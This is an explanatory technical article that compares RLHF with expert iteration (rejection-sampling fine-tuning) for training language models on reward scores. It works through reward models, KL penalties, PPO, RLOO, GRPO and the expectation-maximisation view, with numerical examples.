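# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and expert iteration: how they compare as ways to align language models

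## What are RLHF and expert iteration, and what exactly is being compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and expert iteration are two methods of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Both start with a model that can already answer questions and a score that stands in for human judgement, and both train the model on its own answers. In RLHF, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model after each small batch of scored answers, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In expert iteration, developers sample many answers from the model, keep only the best-scoring ones and train the model to imitate them. OpenAI named RLHF as the method behind the first ChatGPT, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Expert iteration is simpler and comes from research on board games.

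### Language models as policies

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token, and the software draws one. The model then assigns probabilities to the second token in view of the prompt and the first token, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, is the product of these steps:

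π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to text generation. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The number of possible actions is very large by RL standards (the early Llama models choose among 32,000 tokens at every step). In practice the reward usually arrives only once, for the finished answer, and Lambert notes that one can then treat the complete answer as a single action. The policy becomes a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

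Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, only to predict the next token. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers, called demonstrations, and training raises the probability π(y | x) that the model assigns to each demonstration y given its prompt x.

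SFT has limits that careful training can't remove. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of one synonym over another. It also trains the model to give higher probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones, and it requires someone who is able to write the demonstrations.

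### Human comparisons and the reward model

People can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. Preference training therefore shows a person two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The person picks the answer that suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date over one that advises the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it.

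A single choice of this kind carries little information, and nobody can supply one for each of the many thousands of answers that a model produces in training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the collected choices. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that yields one number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

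P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, in which case the training step moves the two scores closer together.

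The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and developers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data scored zero on average.

The scores are fairly noisy estimates. In the same project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Neither RLHF nor expert iteration corrects such errors, since both train the policy towards outputs that score highly.

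### Where RLHF came from

The modern form of RLHF dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function to these choices, while an RL algorithm trained the agent against the current version of that function. They compared the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

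Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and then trained the policy with PPO, an RL algorithm. Human judges preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

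Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. The result was InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and its recipe became the standard one:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model GPT-3 on demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts.
2. Have labellers rank several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and train a reward model on the rankings.
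3. Train the fine-tuned model with PPO against the reward model, on about 31,000 prompts that need no human labels.

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

These experiments established RLHF but did not test whether RL is the right way to train on preferences, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that it is. The supervised models in both projects learned from human-written text and did not use the reward model, so the experiments measured the value of adding preference information to demonstrations. Neither project's main comparison included a model trained by expert iteration, which would have had the same preference information.

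### Where expert iteration came from

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex in 2017, the same year as the work on Atari games and robots. A program can choose a move with a neural network, which proposes one immediately from the board position, or with a tree search, which works through possible continuations and is slower but plays better. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that search finds a good move in one position without learning anything that carries over to the next. A network generalises across positions.

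Expert iteration joins a search and a network in a loop. The search, guided by the network, is the "expert" and picks strong moves in many positions. The network is the "apprentice" and learns to imitate those moves. The improved network then guides the search to still stronger moves, and the cycle repeats. No human player supplies the examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, also trains its network on the results of its own search.

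The expert can be any procedure, not only tree search, that uses extra computation to get better output than the network's first attempt. For language models, a simple procedure is to draw many answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-n sampling when no training follows. If a model answers a certain question well one time in ten, the chance of at least one good answer among 16 independent draws is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If a good answer gets the highest reward whenever there is one, best-of-16 succeeds about eight times as often as a single draw. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then makes the model more likely to produce such an answer on the first try, and a new round can start from the fine-tuned model.

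*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) contains an early example of a single such round. People wrote comments on a model's answer, a language model wrote several revisions, a scoring function rated how well each revision incorporated the comments, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the highest-rated ones. Developers often call the procedure rejection-sampling fine-tuning, especially when there is only one round.

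Unlike best-of-n sampling, a tree search can examine positions partway through a game and drop a bad line early. Best-of-n scores only finished answers and can only choose among those the model produced. The rules of Hex also determine who has won, whereas a reward model trained on human choices can score answers wrongly. The "expert" in the language-model version is therefore only as good as the score used to select answers.

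### Two meanings of "RLHF"

Researchers use the term RLHF in two senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the wide sense, it covers the whole pipeline, from human comparisons through the reward model to the trained policy. In the narrow sense, it covers only the last stage, and only when that stage uses an RL algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues lean towards the narrow sense when they call the stage that uses PPO "RLHF fine-tuning". Lambert uses both senses. His outline of the method ends with an RL optimiser, but elsewhere in his book he calls rejection sampling "the most basic RLHF technique". Meta's report on its Llama 2 models also counts both RL and rejection sampling as RLHF.

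RLHF can be defined broadly enough to include expert iteration, in which case it makes little sense to ask which is better. From here on, we use RLHF in the narrow sense of training a policy by RL against a reward model learned from human preferences. In this sense, expert iteration is an alternative way to do the same job.

The comparison is therefore between two ways of doing the last stage, with the same starting model, prompts and reward. Keeping the reward fixed matters most because its quality can vary independently of the optimiser. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of their reward model by about 1.1%, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8%. A method could do better simply because it used a larger reward model.

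### Distance from the starting model

A reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those in its training data, so developers usually limit how far the policy may move. They measure the distance from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training, normally the product of SFT. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a prompt x is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

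with the sum running over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gave. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

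Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the logarithm in this formula from the reward of each answer. This penalty, now common in RLHF, was meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

Training answers are "on-policy" when they come from the current version of the model being trained. Human demonstrations are not on-policy, and a model's own answers, strictly speaking, stop being on-policy once an update changes the model. RLHF stays close to on-policy because it draws new answers for each small batch. Expert iteration draws a large set of answers from one version of the model and then trains on a selection of them, so as the round goes on, the answers come from an increasingly outdated version.

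### Why experiments without human preferences count

Many of the most careful comparisons of the two methods replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. These experiments involve no human preferences, but they are still informative about the optimiser, because both methods need only a numerical reward for each answer, and each follows the same procedure whether that reward comes from a verifier or from a model of human preferences.

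A verifier also makes the result easier to interpret. When a policy trained against a reward model earns a higher score, its answers may have improved, or the reward model may be overrating them, and distinguishing the two requires new human judgements. With a sound verifier, the training score nearly matches the real goal, so a gap between two trained models on new problems mostly reflects how well each method turned the same reward into ability. For the same reason, these experiments show little about how either method behaves when the reward is wrong. A right-or-wrong mark is also coarser than a preference score, which can rank two acceptable answers, so a method's advantage on mathematics may not carry over to tone or helpfulness.

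## How does each method turn scores into a changed model?

A reward model or a verifier attaches a number to each answer. The training method then has to turn those numbers into changes to the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable values that determine its probabilities. The basic operation is the same in RLHF and expert iteration. For any answer y, calculus gives the direction in which the parameters θ should move for log π(y | x) to rise fastest. This direction is the gradient, ∇log π(y | x), and supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration takes a small step along it. With several answers y₁ to yₙ to the same prompt, a training step can combine their gradients, each with its own weight:

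change in θ ∝ w₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + … + wₙ ∇log π(yₙ | x)

A positive weight raises an answer's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero leaves the answer out of the update. RLHF and expert iteration compute the weights differently.

### What RLHF maximises

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over the training prompts and over answers that the policy itself draws. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. With β = 0.05, a policy that has moved 10 nats must earn at least 0.5 more reward on average to justify the move. A suitable β depends on the scale of the scores. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained one policy on preferences from people and another on preferences from language models that imitated human judges. They settled on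 a β of 0.02 for the first and 0.002 for the second, partly because the two reward models gave scores on different scales.

RL programs usually build the penalty into the reward of each answer, as Stiennon and colleagues did:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

If the policy has become 55 times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4, so the penalty subtracts about 4β from the answer's reward. An answer that the policy gives less often than the reference model does gets a small bonus. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues call the penalty crucial in *Back to Basics* (2024), because a policy that optimises the reward model without it starts to write less coherent text.

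### The policy gradient

Improving J requires its gradient, which is hard to compute for two reasons. First, J is an average over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. Second, the reward model scores finished text, and *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can't differentiate through the step that samples the text, because each token is a discrete choice.

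A short identity removes both obstacles. The average reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) × R(x, y) over all answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇π = π × ∇log π, so the gradient of the sum is

Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The penalty inside R also depends on θ, but the extra term this produces averages to zero. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few answers and scoring them. The reward model only has to supply a number for each answer. The resulting rule weights each answer by its reward and is the core of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

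Raw rewards make poor weights, however, because their zero point is arbitrary. Scores such as 102.0 and 100.5 would both become large positive weights. This does no harm over a very large number of samples, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so they can't all rise. But a real batch contains only a few answers per prompt, and the update would make all of them more likely just because they were sampled.

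The remedy is to use R − b as the weight, where b is a baseline. If b is 101.25, the two answers get weights of +0.75 and −0.75. Any b that doesn't depend on the answer itself leaves the average update unchanged, because the extra term is b times the gradient of Σ π(y | x), which is always one and so has zero gradient. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in each update, often by a lot. RL researchers call R − b the advantage.

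The simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards so far. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt gets a positive weight and a good answer to a hard one may get a negative weight. PPO, RLOO and GRPO replace it with a baseline specific to each prompt.

### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO as a general RL algorithm, before anyone applied it to language models. It treats each token as a separate action. One cycle runs as follows:

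1. The policy answers a batch of prompts. Dubois and colleagues drew 512 answers per cycle.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program credits the score to the last token and charges the KL penalty token by token.
3. A second trained network, the value network, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The program uses these predictions as the baseline.
4. The program makes a few passes over the batch, updating the policy with the resulting advantages and training the value network to predict the observed rewards better.
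5. The program discards the answers and starts again with the updated policy.

The value network lets PPO treat parts of the same answer differently. Suppose it predicts a total reward of 0.3 from the prompt alone and 0.9 after a promising first paragraph, but the answer then goes wrong and receives 0.5, ignoring the KL penalty. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that token. The first token therefore gets +0.2, and the token right after the first paragraph gets −0.4.

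PPO can also use the value network's later predictions in place of part of the final reward. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe this as a trade-off between noise and bias, because predictions vary less from sample to sample than actual rewards do but include the value network's errors. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mix, with λ = 1 using only actual rewards. Dubois and colleagues chose λ = 1, which also gave the highest training reward in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues.

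PPO's other addition limits the size of each step. Because the program makes several updates on one batch, the policy soon differs from the version that wrote the answers. PPO tracks this with the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the program drew it, and for each token it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the token's advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer end. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once the probability reaches 12%, and the batch no longer pushes the token up. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 8%. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 7%, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and the gradient still pulls the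 token back up. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping approximates a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy, without the heavier computation of an earlier algorithm called TRPO.

Clipping restricts how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty restricts how far it moves from the reference model. A token whose probability grows by 20% in each of ten successive batches ends up about six times as likely without ever leaving the clipping interval. Only the KL penalty discourages this gradual drift. In Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

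### RLOO and GRPO

PPO needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the value network is unnecessary when the reward arrives only for a complete answer. They treat the whole answer as one action and compute the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The algorithm is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It draws k answers and gives answer i the weight

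wᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other k − 1 answers)

RLOO leaves an answer's own reward out of its baseline, so the baseline doesn't depend on the answer and the update is still correct on average. The baseline also adjusts to the difficulty of the prompt, since all k answers are to the same prompt. But RLOO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so unlike PPO, it can't separate a good opening from a bad ending.

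Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath project, takes the average over the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

wᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually makes the KL penalty a separate term in the objective. Lambert shows that if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, its weights are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor of k/(k − 1), which can be offset by changing the step size.

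Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the model learns from each question. Suppose a verifier scores eight answers to each of two questions, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the first question, four answers are correct, and each of those four gets a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1. On the second, only one is correct, and it gets 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65. Without the division, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.875. GRPO therefore gives extra influence to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers regard this as a bias and remove the division. Lambert notes that removing it also weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has just begun to solve.

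### The expert-iteration loop

Expert iteration needs neither a baseline nor a value network. A round consists of four steps:

1. Draw n answers to every prompt in the training set from the current model.
2. Score them with the reward model or a verifier.
3. Select the best.
4. Fine-tune on the selected answers with the same loss as for human demonstrations, −log π(y | x) summed over the selection.

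Any further round starts again from step 1 with the new model. Selected answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get a weight of 0, in the sense of weights used above.

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) give a typical example from school mathematics in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They sampled 96 solutions to each training question at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. They then discarded the wrong solutions and the duplicates, fine-tuned on the rest, and repeated the process until accuracy on separate questions stopped improving. For open-ended instructions, Dubois and colleagues got the best results by keeping only the highest-scoring of 16 answers.

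The loop leaves four choices open, and a surprising number of named methods are simply different combinations of them.

Expert iteration can keep the top-scoring answer to each prompt or every answer above a threshold. With a verifier, the threshold rule keeps every correct answer. The top-answer rule keeps one example per prompt, even if the best answer is poor. A threshold drops prompts without a good answer but gives easy prompts more influence. With 96 draws per question, a question the model solves 90% of the time yields about 86 correct solutions, while one it solves 1% of the time yields about one. Removing duplicates reduces this imbalance.

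Selecting examples by their final answer can also let bad reasoning into the training set. *STaR* (2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, which keeps the model's written reasoning whenever it leads to the correct answer. The method needs questions and answers for training but no worked solutions, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes. When the model gets a question wrong, the method shows it the right answer, asks for reasoning that leads there and adds the result to the training set. *STaR* reports that the method struggles with yes-or-no questions, where even bad reasoning is often right by chance. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addresses a similar problem in models that can choose to search for information or answer directly. Its procedure first finds sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward, then picks the best example among them, so that a single lucky guess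 doesn't enter the training set.

Each round of fine-tuning can start from the latest model or from the original one. Restarting from the original keeps parameter changes from building up across rounds, so earlier rounds affect the new model only through the examples they helped to produce. Havrilla and colleagues restarted from the pretrained model every time and found this crucial for the best performance, as the developers of STaR had earlier.

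**How many rounds to run.** A single round trains the model to imitate best-of-n sampling, so people sometimes call it best-of-n cloning. Dubois and colleagues ran one round, starting from their SFT model. More rounds compound the selection. If a model copied best-of-16 perfectly and a second round chose the best of 16 new answers, the result would match the best of 256 answers from the original model, because each of the 16 would already be the best of 16. In practice, fine-tuning copies the selection only approximately.

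Methods differ in how they reuse earlier data. Havrilla and colleagues added each round's solutions to those of previous rounds. This gives the model more numerous and varied examples, but many come from weaker versions of it. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) reuses data within a round. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes a "Grow" step that generates a large dataset, followed by several "Improve" steps that train on it. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies this to one generation step and one improvement step per iteration.

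The table below also includes RAFT and SuperHF. RAFT (2023) repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the best of K answers. SuperHF, from Mukobi and colleagues, draws a group of answers (16, for example), keeps the best, and takes only one training step before drawing a new group. Because "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" can refer to several procedures, its entry follows the description in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026).

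| Variant | Answers kept | Fine-tuning starts from | Rounds | Data in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Every correct one, plus reasoning written with the answer known | Original model | Many | That round's solutions |
| RAFT | Top answer per prompt | Latest model | Many | New answers |
| ReST | Every answer that scores well enough | Latest model | Many | One large set, reused for several fine-tuning steps |
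| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Top answer or top few per prompt | Current model | Often one | That round's selection |
| SuperHF | Top answer per prompt | Latest model | Many, each a single training step | New answers |
| Best-of-n cloning | Top answer per prompt | SFT model | One | One selection |
| Expert iteration by Havrilla and colleagues | Every correct one, without duplicates | Pretrained model | Until accuracy levels off | All rounds together |

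### Four answers under both methods

Suppose a model gives four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, which score 2, 1, 0 and −3. This example ignores the KL penalty. Expert iteration with the top-answer rule keeps A. RLOO weights each answer by its score minus the average of the other three scores. For A, that average is (1 + 0 − 3)/3 = −2/3, so its weight is 2 + 2/3 = 8/3. For D, the average is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, so its weight is −3 − 1 = −4.

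| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Average of the other three | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| RLOO weight | 8/3 | 4/3 | 0 | −4 |
| GRPO weight | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| Expert-iteration weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A very small model can show what the weights do. It can give only these four answers, each with a probability of 25%. It stores one adjustable number per answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. A step along the gradient for A raises A's number by 0.75 times the step size and lowers each of the others by 0.25 times the step size.

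With a step size of 0.1, one expert-iteration update raises A's probability to 26.9% and lowers B, C and D to 24.4% each. D, the worst answer, loses probability only because A gains it, and it loses as much as B, the second-best. RLOO's weights add up to zero, so in this model the side effects cancel and each answer's number changes by its own weight times the step size. After the RLOO update, the probabilities are 31.7% for A, 27.7% for B, 24.3% for C and 16.3% for D.

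RLOO's update is larger partly because its weights are larger, and a developer could compensate by using a bigger step for expert iteration. If that step raises A to 31.7%, as RLOO does, the other three answers end up at 22.8% each. D is still well above its 16.3% under RLOO, and B has fallen even though it was a fairly good answer.

In a real language model, training on one answer also affects others that share its words, because the answers aren't stored separately. If A and D open with the same sentence, imitating A makes that opening more likely and may raise the probability of D. RLOO pushes the probability of A up and that of D down, so the two effects partly cancel on the shared sentence and more of the update goes to the words that distinguish the answers.

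### The differences so far

The example shows that RL learns from rejected answers, while expert iteration discards them. If three of the four answers are correct, RLOO gives the correct ones a weight of 1/3 each and the wrong one −1, while a rule that keeps every correct answer gives them 1 each and the wrong one 0. If all four are correct, every RLOO weight is zero, so RLOO learns nothing from the prompt, but the selection rule still trains on all four answers at full weight.

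RL needs fresh samples partly because it gives some answers negative weights. Imitation has an end point, since a model can't give an answer a probability above one. Pushing an answer down has no such limit, because the logarithm of its probability can fall indefinitely. When the program keeps drawing new answers, a bad answer that has become rare soon stops appearing in the batches, so training stops pushing it down, whereas in a fixed dataset it would appear on every pass. PPO therefore uses its answers briefly and clips the updates. Dubois and colleagues made two passes over each batch of 512 before discarding it, and Havrilla and colleagues made four passes over 1,024. Expert iteration gives no answer a negative weight, so it can more safely keep training on a round's answers as they go out of date.

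The methods also use different amounts of information from the scores. If D's score changes from −3 to −30, expert iteration makes the same update as before, but RLOO's weights become 35/3, 31/3, 9 and −31. C, which had no weight, now gets a large positive one, and the gap between A and B is small compared with their weights. GRPO's division shrinks the weights to 0.65, 0.58, 0.50 and −1.73, but those of A, B and C remain close together. A single extreme score, which may be a mistake by the reward model, can therefore dominate an RL update for that prompt. Expert iteration has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the gap between scores. If A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.99, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A only a 50.25% chance of being the answer a person prefers, yet A still gets all the weight.

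Unlike most versions of expert iteration, the standard RLHF objective contains an explicit KL penalty. SuperHF is an exception, but its penalty puts the two models in the opposite order, KL(π_ref ‖ π). That penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so it grows when the trained model stops giving answers that the reference model gives. In the other versions, developers control the distance from the starting model indirectly, through the number of answers per prompt, the amount of fine-tuning, the number of rounds and whether they restart from the original model.

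## Is expert iteration itself a form of reinforcement learning?

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first update in a round of expert iteration is, on average, a policy-gradient update. RLOO and expert iteration gave answers A to D very different weights in a single batch, but much of that difference cancels over many batches. The match is not exact for later updates in the round or for other kinds of reward.

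### The gradient identity

Suppose a verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and leave out the KL penalty. Let p be the policy's success probability on a prompt, which is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct answers. This is also the average reward, so the policy gradient becomes

∇p = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

Wrong answers have R = 0 and add nothing to the gradient. To estimate the right-hand side, a program can draw N answers, add up ∇log π(y | x) for the correct ones and divide by N. Fine-tuning on every accepted answer adds up the same gradients. Dividing by N only changes the step size, because N is the same for every prompt. One step of fine-tuning on all accepted answers therefore has the same expected direction as one step of REINFORCE without a baseline.

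A baseline doesn't change the average update, so RLOO has this expected direction too. Expert iteration can ignore wrong answers because probabilities sum to one, so raising the total probability of correct answers lowers that of wrong answers by the same amount. With a baseline of 1, correct answers get a weight of 0 and wrong ones get −1, and the average update is still ∇p. Training only on correct answers therefore starts in the same direction, on average, as training only on wrong ones, although the noise in each update can differ a great deal.

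The answers have to come from the model itself, because the sum estimates ∇p only if answers are drawn as often as the model would produce them. A human demonstration is in the dataset however improbable it is under the model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations equals a policy gradient with an extra factor of 1/π(y | x), so a demonstration with a probability of one in a million counts as if its reward were a million. Fine-tuning on fresh samples from the model does not add this factor.

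### How much each prompt counts

Fine-tuning on every accepted answer gives easy prompts more examples. A developer can correct for this by dividing each prompt's sum by its number of accepted answers instead of by N. The result estimates the average gradient of a correct answer, which is

E[ ∇log π(y | x) given that y is correct ] = ∇p / p = ∇log p

Keeping one randomly chosen correct answer per prompt has the same effect. The first step then raises the average of log p, rather than the average of p as it does when every correct answer is kept.

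Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, put several algorithms into this form. Each one maximises the average of h(p) over the training prompts, where h is some increasing function. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p itself. For rejection sampling with equal weight per prompt, it is log p. For GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), it is 2 arcsin √p, at least in the idealised case of very many answers per prompt. The derivative of h is the weight that multiplies ∇p for each prompt:

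| Success probability p | Plain policy gradient: 1 | Logarithm: 1/p | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 10.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.05 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because changing the step size rescales the whole column. The logarithm gives a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time nine times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time, while GRPO gives them equal weight.

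Actual recipes often fall between the plain policy gradient and the gradient of log p, though RAFT, as *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines it, sums over all accepted answers and so matches the plain policy gradient. ReST-EM, the method in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept at most 10 correct ones. A problem with p = 0.9 yields about 29 correct solutions, of which 10 are kept, while one with p = 0.1 yields about 3, all of which are kept. Each kept solution contributes ∇log p on average, which equals ∇p/p, so the harder problem's ∇p gets about 2.9 times the weight of the easier one's. That ratio would be 1 without the cap and 9 if the objective were log p.

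Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. With a single prompt, every increasing h gives the same optimization problem. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, every increasing h has the same best solution, answering every prompt correctly. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue for the logarithm in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the expansion

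log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k independent answers are all wrong. Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k at once, while the plain policy gradient keeps only the first term. Their algorithm, MaxRL, is an ordinary RL loop that divides by the number of successes. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets, and its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. In a separate run on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL learned more slowly at first and overtook GRPO and RLOO only after about 30 passes through the data.

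These results suggest that the weighting matters in practice, at least for models that can't solve every problem. They are weaker evidence for expert iteration, because MaxRL subtracts a baseline and so also learns from wrong answers. Its success shows that an RL algorithm can use the logarithm's weighting without discarding any samples.

### Expert iteration as expectation-maximisation

The identity describes a single small step, but a round of expert iteration takes many steps on the same data. *Beyond Human Data* explains the whole round as expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Let q be any probability distribution over the correct answers to a prompt. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

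log p ≥ Σ q(y) × log( π(y | x) / q(y) )

with the sum running over correct answers. EM raises this lower bound in two alternating steps:

1. The E-step keeps the policy fixed and chooses the best q. This is the policy restricted to correct answers, q(y) = π(y | x)/p, for which the bound equals log p exactly. Drawing answers and discarding the wrong ones produces samples from this q.
2. The M-step keeps q fixed and changes the policy to raise the bound, which means fine-tuning on the accepted answers.

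If both steps are exact, log p can't fall. After the E-step, the bound equals the old log p. The M-step doesn't lower the bound, and the new log p is at least as high as the bound.

Suppose the model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 6% and 4% and is wrong otherwise. The E-step produces a q of 60% and 40%, and a model that copied q perfectly would never fail on this prompt again. Real models share parameters across prompts, and developers stop fine-tuning before the copy is perfect, so one round usually isn't enough. (Whether repeated rounds and RLHF lead to the same final distribution is a separate question.)

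In EM, the sampling policy stays fixed for the whole round. The Google DeepMind paper that introduced ReST-EM presents this as a practical advantage, since generating data separately from training makes it easier to work with very large models. The paper also fits earlier methods into the EM framework. The original expert iteration uses tree search to generate samples for the E-step, and RAFT alternates the two steps over small batches.

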